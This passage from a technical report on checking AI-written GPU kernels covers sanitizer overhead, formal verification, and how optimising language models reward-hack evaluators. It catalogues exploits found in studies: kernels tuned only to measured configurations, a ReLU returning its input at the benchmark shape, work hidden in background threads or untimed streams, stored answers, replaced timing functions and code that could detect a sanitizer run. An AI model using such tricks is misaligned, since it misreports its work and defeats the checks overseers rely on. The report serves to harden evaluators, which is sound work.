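The last three tools are faster mainly because they don't patch compiled code as the program runs. In SuperCollider and cuCatch, the compiler inserts the checks and can optimise them together with the kernel. NVIDIA reports that memcheck's compile-time mode reduces the overhead, in some cases by nearly a factor of ten, but this excludes the time to recompile. The evaluator has to compile each candidate twice, once with the checks and once without. For a short test, the second compilation may take more time than the faster checks save.

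Hardware support could reduce the slowdown further. In simulations, Ibn Ziad and colleagues found that their proposed hardware, GPUArmor, slowed kernels by 8%, compared with 36% for cuCatch. Checking accesses and looking up buffer bounds caused only about 2 of the 8 percentage points. The other 6 arose because the added instructions interfered with the compiler's optimisations.

Sanitizers also need memory for their records. Lu and colleagues report that CuSafe adds 0.3%, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues report that cuCatch adds 12.5%. iGUARD, the research tool that tracks races in global memory, multiplied the memory use of six graph programs by 1.8 to 4.6. It ran out of memory on a seventh, which normally needs 15.3 GiB. SuperCollider, which keeps no such records, added only 109 MiB on average to the same programs. A kernel that nearly fills the GPU's memory may therefore need a smaller test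 input under some tools.

### Why a sanitized run cannot supply the speed score

Timing the candidate and the reference under the same sanitizer gives an accurate speedup only if the tool slows both equally. Racecheck's slowdown on the HeCBench programs ranged from a factor of 2.3 to more than 70,000, so two kernels for the same task could have very different slowdowns.

Suppose the reference normally takes 40 microseconds and the candidate 20, a speedup of 2. If the candidate makes heavier use of shared memory, racecheck might slow the reference by a factor of 10 and the candidate by a factor of 50. The times would then be 400 and 1,000 microseconds, a speedup of 0.4. An optimiser given this score would learn to avoid the instructions that racecheck monitors, even where they make the kernel faster.

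Checks can even speed up a program. One HeCBench program, in which many threads add to shared totals, ran faster with SuperCollider's random pauses than without them. Stephenson and colleagues suspect the pauses kept the threads from competing for the same memory. The evaluator therefore needs a separate, unsanitized run for timing, with PyTorch's memory caching switched back on.

### A budget for 1,000 candidates

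An evaluator can keep costs down by running cheap checks on every candidate and expensive ones only on a candidate that is about to become the new best. The following estimate is for a search over 1,000 candidates on one H100. It assumes that:

- Compiling, testing and timing a candidate without these checks takes 30 seconds.
- The evaluator tests each candidate on five inputs and fills all 80 GB before each run, which takes 5 × 24 milliseconds, or 0.12 seconds.
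- Half of the candidates match the reference and go on to a differential run. The five extra runs take 0.2 seconds, including fills, restoring the inputs and comparing the outputs.
- Fifty candidates would become the new best.
- A correctness run of a compiled candidate in a fresh process takes 10 seconds without a tool, mostly to load PyTorch. The slowdowns measured for cuFuzz's 14 programs apply to it.

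The figure of 50 is deliberately high. If 500 correct candidates arrived in random order of speed, about 7 would be expected to set a new best (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500), though a search that steadily improves its kernels produces more.

Compute Sanitizer's tools can't run together in one process, so each needs its own run. Memcheck takes about 16 seconds, initcheck 15 and racecheck 29, which makes 60 seconds per candidate.

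| Check | Candidates | Extra time per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill memory before each correctness run | 1,000 | 0.12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Repeat over a second pattern | 500 | 0.2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Memcheck, initcheck and racecheck | 50 | 60 seconds | 50 minutes |

The checks add about 54 minutes to a search that would otherwise take 8.3 hours, an increase of 11%. Running the sanitizers on all 500 correct candidates would take more than 8 hours and roughly double the length of the search. Running them on all 1,000 candidates would take nearly 17 hours.

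The sanitizer estimate is the least certain, because cuFuzz's programs were compiled CUDA applications that didn't load PyTorch. Even a much larger GPU slowdown can fit the time budget if the evaluator launches the candidate only once per input and skips the timing runs. Five launches of a 1-millisecond kernel normally take 5 milliseconds. At racecheck's average slowdown of 178 times on HeCBench, they take 0.9 seconds, still far less than the start-up time. At the worst slowdown, about 70,000 times, they take 6 minutes, so the evaluator should set a time limit and record a timeout as a missing result, not a pass.

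Repeated runs without a sanitizer are fast enough to do for every new best kernel. Catching a race that appears in 1% of runs with 95% probability takes 299 runs, which is about 0.3 seconds of GPU time for a 1-millisecond kernel.

Results from cuFuzz support running sanitizers on only some inputs. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis used it to find 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. Compute Sanitizer's tools detected 30 of the bugs (13 out-of-bounds accesses, 12 uninitialised reads and 5 races). Given 24 hours per program, a version that sanitized every input found 28 of the 43 bugs. A version that sanitized only inputs that took a new path through the code found 36, because it had time to try more inputs. Versions without GPU sanitizers found at most 11.

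An evaluator could choose test inputs in the same way. If a kernel has separate branches for aligned and unaligned tensors, sanitizing one input per branch is a better use of time than sanitizing five inputs that take the same branch.

Checking only each new fastest kernel suits a search that keeps only the fastest. It protects reinforcement learning less well, because every kernel that passes earns a reward and influences the model, even if it isn't the fastest. Sanitizing a random tenth of the 500 correct candidates would also take 50 minutes, but faulty kernels among the other 450 would still earn rewards.

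### What a proof costs

Unlike a sanitizer, a formal verifier tries to prove that a kernel is safe for every input that meets stated conditions. KernelArmor, the system that Chatterjee and colleagues published in November 2026, works as follows:

1. A language model adds annotations to the kernel as comments. They state what must be true at the start, such as the length and alignment of each buffer, what each loop preserves, and which thread may read or write each memory cell.
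2. A separate program removes the annotations and checks that the remaining code is identical to the code before annotation, so the model cannot make the proof easier by changing the kernel.
3. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, tries to prove that every access is in bounds and aligned and that no two threads conflict.
4. If the proof fails, the model revises the annotations using the verifier's error messages and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

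Of 740 AI-written and production implementations, 84 received the verdict "verified", 582 "potential bug" and 74 "inconclusive". A "potential bug" verdict comes with a counterexample, a set of values for which some access or calculation is unsafe. A kernel can get this verdict without failing a test, and many counterexamples involve sizes that the benchmark never uses.

For example, one pooling kernel multiplies an image's position in the batch by the number of channels, using 32-bit arithmetic. KernelArmor's counterexample has image number 65,536 and 32,768 channels, which multiply to 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Even with one pixel per image, the input would take up 8.6 GB. Integer overflow was the main finding in 311 of the 582 cases. Other findings are much easier to trigger, such as the layer normalisation kernel's write outside its shared memory at a batch size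 of 257.

An evaluator should therefore read the counterexample before rejecting a kernel. If the task allows the input it uses, the kernel has a bug. Otherwise, the code that launches the kernel can reject that input, and the evaluator can then exclude it from verification. Fuzzing can also produce false alarms. When Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis tested 22 kernels in isolation with arbitrary arguments, they got 16 false alarms, because the surrounding programs would never have passed those arguments. They got none when they tested the whole programs.

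### A verifier inside the search

Chatterjee and colleagues tested KernelArmor as a check on candidate kernels during a search. In each of 77 runs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had eight rounds to speed up a KernelBench task. Whenever a correct candidate would have become the new best, KernelArmor had to verify it first. If verification failed, the agent received the reason and could try to fix the kernel.

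All 77 runs with the gate ended with a verified kernel, compared with 12 of 77 without it. The geometric mean speedup with the gate was 99% of that without it. The fixes, such as using 64-bit arithmetic or loading numbers one at a time when a tensor is misaligned, had no measurable effect on speed.

Some of the improvement may come from the prompt for the gated runs, which asked for kernels that are safe on every input the surrounding code accepts. The 99% also depends on the sentence in the prompt that told the agent it could use cuBLAS. Using the speedups from before the researchers added that sentence would lower the overall figure to about two thirds.

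The verifier also rejected some good candidates. In 13 of the 77 runs, it rejected a kernel that was more than 1% faster than the run's final kernel. It rejected the fastest such kernel for a potential bug in only 4 of these runs. In 7, it could not complete a proof, and in 2, the kernel used a library setting that the verifier did not support.

A single verification took a median of 12 minutes, about 12 times the estimate for three sanitizer runs. Verification took 1.45 hours in the median search and 5.3 hours in the longest. At 12 minutes each, verifying 50 new bests in the 1,000-candidate search would take 10 hours. The proofs run on CPUs, so the GPU can test other candidates in the meantime. The language model would add about $180 for 50 verifications, based on the average of $3.58 per implementation in the wider test of 740.

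Running the checks only at the end of the search would save time but lose many of their benefits. Chatterjee and colleagues filtered the candidates from the runs without the gate, keeping only those that KernelArmor could verify. Just 31 of the 77 runs had a kernel left, and it was often a slow one from an early round. For layer normalisation, the speedup was 1.74, compared with 8.3 when the agent received the verifier's feedback during the search.

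Some faster analyses check only for races. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (2026) presents a tool that checks a program as it compiles. The check took between a few milliseconds and five minutes. An older tool, FaialAA, took 1 to 7 seconds but missed many races and raised many false alarms. Another tool, GKLEE, was still running after a day on several programs, including a matrix multiplication.

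KernelArmor does not prove that a kernel computes the right answer. A kernel that returns immediately without writing anything makes no unsafe accesses and has no races, so the evaluator still needs to poison memory and compare the output with the reference.

In KuiperBench, by contrast, AI agents write kernels and their proofs together, using Kuiper, a system for writing GPU programs in F\*, a programming language that checks proofs about code. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the benchmark covers all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The proofs cover both what the kernel computes and its memory safety, but the agent has to write in Kuiper instead of ordinary CUDA.

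## Whether an optimiser can get past the checks

A faulty kernel can pass a check because the check happens to miss an ordinary bug. It can also pass because the bug raised the kernel's score and the search kept it, even though the optimiser wasn't trying to get past the check. Or the optimiser may have written the kernel specifically to get past the check.

The published detection rates for sanitizers are for ordinary bugs. A search favours bugs that pass the checks and make a kernel look faster, even without any intent to cheat, because it keeps whichever candidate scores highest. Suppose that 1 candidate in 100 has a bug that passes every test and makes the kernel look faster than any correct one. In a search over 100 candidates, the chance that at least one has such a bug, and so that a faulty kernel wins, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over 1,000 candidates, it is more than 99.99%. Wafer's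 104× kernel was probably selected this way, since the excessive amount of shared memory it requested looks like a mistake.

### Gains that vanish on new configurations

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how a search affects kernels when nobody asks the model to cheat. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) optimised kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple GPU. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model received the best kernel so far with detailed feedback and wrote a new version. The new version replaced the previous best if it scored higher on a few fixed configurations, such as particular tensor sizes. After the search, Gallego tested the final kernel on one configuration the search had not measured.

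The models achieved a speedup of at least 5% in 53 runs, but in 16 of these (30%) the gain did not carry over to a new configuration. Nine of the 16 kernels were tuned only to the measured configurations, three relied on some regularity in the test data or sizes, and two gave wrong answers on the new configuration. The last two were harmless, because the new configuration already ran too close to the hardware's limit to be sped up.

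In one cryptographic task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a separate fast path for degree 2 that made the kernel 8.14 times faster, but at degree 3 the kernel ran at 0.90 times its original speed. In another winning kernel, Opus rewrote a subroutine that the compiler copied into each thread 3 times in the measured mode but 15 times in the other mode. In that other mode, the kernel ran out of registers and fell to about a third of its original speed, and the code had no special branch for a reviewer to notice. *Metal-Sci* (2026), which introduced the scientific tasks, describes a winner that was 10.6 times faster and passed every test, but drew samples from the wrong distribution at a new size.

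The 30% figure may be too low. Three task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning kernels contained code written for it but still counted as successes. When Gallego removed this information and repeated the runs, the code that depended on it disappeared. Keeping the configuration secret doesn't help if a model can guess it, for example because it is a standard hash length. Held-out sizes that aren't powers of two worked better.

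The study used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once, so the exact rate is uncertain. It measured speed and correct output, not memory faults, but the same incentive applies to memory checks. If an evaluator runs initcheck at only one tensor size, the optimiser is not penalised for code that reads uninitialised memory at other sizes.

Gallego also derives a limit on how far a score can be trusted after a search. Let N be the number of randomly chosen test configurations, B the width of the range of possible scores, and k the total number of bits of feedback. With probability 1 − β, the kernel's true average score is no lower than its measured score minus

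r = B × √(((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

With ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round, three configurations and 95% confidence, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range, so the measured score gives no guarantee. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations. This is a worst case, but it shows why an evaluator should keep some tests out of the search altogether. Withholding all feedback would be a poor solution, because an optimiser that isn't exploiting the checks still needs error messages to repair its kernels.

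### What each check takes for granted

Unlike an ordinary bug, an optimiser's code might detect that a check is running, so the assumptions behind each check need protection.

| Assumption | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel cannot predict the fill | Draw new random values for every run | A boolean cell has only two possible values |
| The kernel behaves alike in both halves of a differential run | Use a new process for each run and put the fill patterns in random order | Both runs may differ from the timed ones |
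| The checked code is the code that the evaluator times | Compile once and use the same binary, confirmed by its hash | Some checks need their own binary, and a program can load more code as it runs |
| The kernel cannot alter the evaluator | Compare outputs and keep time in a separate process | The candidate still shares the GPU and its driver |
| The tests exercise the code that users will run | Add shapes and values that the optimiser has not seen | No finite set of tests covers every case |

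PyTorch's built-in fill values are public and never change, so they are better at catching accidental bugs than deliberate evasion. With random fills, the evaluator can publish its code as long as it keeps each run's seed outside the candidate's process. *CANN Bench* instead relies partly on keeping the details of what triggers its defences secret.

Using the same binary is difficult because Memcheck's compile-time mode and SuperCollider both need a specially compiled version. The evaluator therefore has to build both that version and the ordinary one itself from the same source. *SOL-ExecBench* also reports submissions that disguised precompiled machine code as text and loaded it during the run. A hash of the main binary does not cover that code, so the evaluator has to block such loading or record what the program loads.

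Testing kernels on unseen ranges of values can expose shortcuts that testing with unseen random seeds does not. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that returned its input unchanged whenever the tensor had the benchmark's shape. The benchmark's inputs were all between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing, so the kernel passed with a 374-fold speedup. The researchers retested kernels on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and found that shortcuts of this kind affected 11.6% of problems.

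They left the shapes unchanged because writing a kernel for one fixed shape is a legitimate optimisation. An evaluator should therefore use unseen shapes only where the task requires the kernel to support them. Even for a task with one fixed shape, an evaluator can reasonably require the kernel to reject other shapes with an error instead of accessing memory out of bounds.

### Why a sanitizer run is recognisable

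An evaluator can make some checks part of every run. Before each launch, including the timed ones, it can put random values in the output buffer and its guard zones, and then clear the cache as usual. It chooses which outputs and guard zones to inspect only after the kernel has finished, so the kernel can't behave differently on the inspected runs.

Inspecting a few runs is enough to catch large cheats. Suppose that an evaluator takes the mean of 100 timed runs and a kernel skips its work in c of them. If the evaluator inspects k runs at random, the chance that it misses all the skipped ones is

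C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. To double its measured speed, the kernel has to skip at least half of the runs, and 5 inspections then miss the fault only 2.8% of the time. A gain of about 10% requires skipping only 9 runs. Five inspections would probably miss those, but 30 would miss them only 3.4% of the time. Each run needs new inputs, or a stored answer would pass, so each inspection also costs a run of the reference. An evaluator that can afford it should inspect every run.

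This isn't possible with sanitizers, because the evaluator has to turn them on before the kernel starts. They slow the program, load extra code into its process and usually require different memory settings in PyTorch. A program could in principle detect any of these differences. If the evaluator hid one, the others would remain, and hiding the slowdown would mean slowing every timed run equally. Anyone relying on a clean sanitizer report therefore has to assume that the kernel behaves the same way without the sanitizer.

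The evaluator can test that assumption but not remove it. It can run the same binary on the same inputs with and without the sanitizer and require identical outputs, at least for kernels whose output does not vary between runs. It can also compare the names and number of kernels launched in each run. These comparisons would detect a candidate that switches to a different, safe kernel under the sanitizer, but not one that changes its behaviour within a single kernel and leaves the output unchanged.

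A formal proof avoids the problem because it involves no test run that a kernel could detect. For example, *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* reports proving in about 46 seconds that a convolution kernel written by a language model matched its reference.

### Exploits found in benchmarks and competitions

None of the studies below reports how often an optimiser evades a sanitizer. They mostly concern attacks on the timer, the comparison or the rules of the task.

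NVIDIA ran its own optimising agents on the 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench* and flagged 14.5% of their submissions for reward hacking. The benchmark's designers sort the exploits into three groups:

| Group | What the submitted code did | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Moved work to a background thread | Count the threads |
| Concurrency | Moved work to a stream that the timer did not cover | Forbid extra streams |
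| Concurrency | Used a PyTorch feature to run work in parallel | Have a language model review the code |
| Stored state | Saved an answer and returned it during timing | Clone inputs, change memory addresses and review the code |
| Stored state | Returned an object that computed its values only when compared | Accept only ordinary tensors |
| Stored state | Stopped computing after the first correct result | Run several tests with random inputs |
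| Environment | Replaced the timing functions | Check that the functions are still the originals |
| Environment | Calculated at lower precision than the task required | Tighten the tolerance |

The evaluator also runs each submission in its own process, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline. The 14.5% leaves out any exploit that these defences missed.

*PassNet* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher rate for a related task, in which models write optimisation rules for a compiler. During development, 29% to 50% of submissions from leading models contained exploitation. The most common form was calling an existing library function instead of doing the task. A scan of the source code stopped 78% of violations, and a monitor that intercepted operations as the program ran found another 18%. The researchers then found that faulty code could pass the checks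 because of answers left in GPU memory, which they prevented by running the candidate before the reference. They call this an arms race, in which each defence exposed another weakness.

Public competitions give participants more opportunity to study the evaluator. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelGuard, a defence for contests in which anyone can read the evaluation code. KernelGuard applies rules written by experts, rejects impossibly fast results and uses a language model to look for cheating. When the model identifies a new exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes an automatic rule that takes little compute to run. In three competitions for AMD GPUs, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organisers added KernelGuard.

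That is a ninefold fall in real use, but it comes from comparing two periods, not from a controlled experiment, so participants may have changed for other reasons. The count also includes only hacks that someone recognised.

Speed limits based on hardware are hard to dispute, but they catch only extreme cases. Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. If a kernel that does all the work takes 0.2 milliseconds, one that skips 30% of it might take 0.14 and still be above that minimum.

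### Hardening an evaluator automatically

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had language models search for weaknesses in KernelBench's evaluator and repair them. One agent, the hacker, could read the evaluator's code and tried to get a high score without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changed the evaluator to block the exploit. Each change took effect only if an honest solution still passed. Fixes found on one task were also applied to the others.

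Both agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then tested the hardened evaluator against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They told each model to cheat on a matrix multiplication task without showing it the evaluator's code, and collected 49 attempts from each. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attempts against the original evaluator and Opus in 61%, but neither succeeded against the hardened one.

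In a second test, Gemini received descriptions of 15 exploits that other teams had published. Eleven attacked the timing or comparison, three used statistical properties of the test inputs, and one skipped redundant steps in the task. One of the eleven reused a stale answer from leftover memory. Success fell from 62% of 133 attempts to none. The final evaluator runs the reference and the candidate in separate processes, which probably stopped the stale-answer exploit, since PyTorch's allocator does not share freed memory between processes. The other defences protect Python's built-in functions and the timer, reject tensors that delay their computation, and make random seeds unpredictable. They include neither poisoning nor a sanitizer.

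The zeros may overstate how well the evaluator resists attacks. An attack counted as successful only if it passed with a reported speedup of at least 12, so a kernel that skipped half its output and doubled its speed would have counted as a failed attack even if the evaluator accepted it. The researchers also collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the evaluator, so the attackers never learned from rejections, whereas a model in reinforcement learning would. Finally, zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

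The unedited evaluator from the loop also rejected every honest kernel in the test. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution as the honest kernel. That solution never called PyTorch's standard function for compiling CUDA code, so nobody noticed when a fix disabled the function. After the fixer relaxed two rules, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks.

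### Can cheating cost more than it earns?

One argument for combining imperfect checks is that they only have to make cheating less rewarding than honest work. Under the score used to train Kevin, an honest speedup of 1.5 scores 1.8. A fake speedup of 100 scores 100.3 if it passes and nothing if it fails, so cheating scores higher on average unless the evaluator catches more than 98.2% of attempts. If the evaluator also rejects any speedup above 3 because the hardware can't achieve it, the best fake scores 3.3, and the other checks need to catch just over 45% of attempts.

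Baslak and colleagues argue for layers of this kind, with resource-intensive reviews gradually turning into lightweight rules. But the layers catch fewer faults together than their separate detection rates imply. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent, but they rarely are. Fills, guard zones and comparisons all fail if the candidate can alter the evaluator, and a search tends to find whatever weakness the checks share.

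The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, is less optimistic. It says designing rewards that withstand an adversary is an open problem, because new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect. It recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand even if they pass every automatic check.

Zhong and colleagues stopped every attack in their test set, but their own hacker, which could read the evaluator's code, was still finding new exploits when the 14 rounds ended. Layered checks work well against known exploits and make others harder to find, but no study has shown that they stop a capable model that keeps adapting to them.

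### Testing an evaluator with faulty kernels

An evaluator's developers can measure its errors by submitting kernels whose faults they already know. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) did this for numerical errors, using correct kernels and faulty ones that imitated typical mistakes by language models, such as leaving out a factor of 0.5. Sarkar's evaluator varied the tensor shapes and compared each result with a 64-bit reference. It caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After one more kernel of each kind was added, it caught all 10 faulty kernels and passed all 16 correct ones on each of five GPU models.

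Test shapes made a large difference. One faulty softmax failed 6 of 10 tests at awkward sizes and none of 10 at regular ones. But Sarkar chose the faults, and none involved leftover memory or evasion. Even if the 9 kernels were a random sample of such mistakes, catching them all would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Repeating the test on five GPUs does not enlarge the sample, because the faults are the same.

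For memory checks, each faulty kernel should have a correct counterpart that a careless check might reject:

| Deliberate fault | Check that should catch it | Correct kernel that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Returns output that it never wrote | Fill of free memory | Writes every cell, including some legitimate NaNs |
| Adds to a cell without clearing it | Differential run | Adds to a buffer that the task says is already initialised |
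| Reads unwritten scratch memory and discards the value | Initcheck | Leaves padding unwritten and never reads it |
| Writes one element past the end | Guard zone | Writes exactly up to the last element |
| Lacks a barrier in shared memory | Racecheck | Uses atomic additions whose order varies |
| Is correct only at the benchmark's shape | Unseen shapes | Has a fast path for one shape and a correct path for the rest |

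KernelBench's do-nothing matrix multiplication is an existing example of the first fault. The test then has four steps:

1. The developers run each faulty kernel with the check turned off and confirm that the fault occurs and the kernel passes. Otherwise, some other test may get the credit.
2. They turn the check on and submit the faulty and correct kernels in the same way as any candidate.
3. They record each kernel as accepted, rejected or undecided. A timeout or a sanitizer that ran out of memory counts as undecided.
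4. They calculate the error rates separately for each type of fault:

miss rate = faulty kernels accepted / all faulty kernels

false-alarm rate = correct kernels rejected / all correct kernels.

The share of accepted kernels that are faulty differs from the miss rate because it also depends on how many faulty kernels the optimiser submits. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are faulty, the miss rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. The evaluator accepts 10 faulty kernels and 882 correct ones, so only 1.1% of accepted kernels are faulty. But if those 10 have the highest measured speeds, choosing the fastest accepted kernel will select a faulty one.

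Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, applied such measures to six evaluators from published systems. On two large collections of AI-written CUDA kernels, the evaluators accepted between 45% and 87% of the kernels that failed the audit. Across all seven collections, they rejected between 5% and 12% of the kernels that passed it. Most of the faults were calls to library functions that the researchers' rules prohibited, not memory errors. Human reviewers with more lenient rules found fewer faults among the accepted kernels.

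The choice of test kernels can also change which evaluator has the lowest miss rate. When Li and colleagues added 60 kernels built to call prohibited libraries, one evaluator moved from second-lowest to lowest because it scanned for those calls. Their own audit caught 10 of 12 other planted faults, missing one kernel that returned a stale stored result and one that worked only for particular shapes. They did not test kernels that adapt to the audit.

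Shah and Shrestha require their verifier to reject 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that stores an answer and one that works at only a single shape, and to accept a correct reference. A set of this size is useful for finding gaps but too small to establish a low miss rate. Even an evaluator that catches every kernel in a random sample of one type of fault needs a sample of at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate for that type is below 5%. The developers should keep some of the faulty kernels aside while they adjust the checks, or they will tune the evaluator to the same kernels they use to test it.
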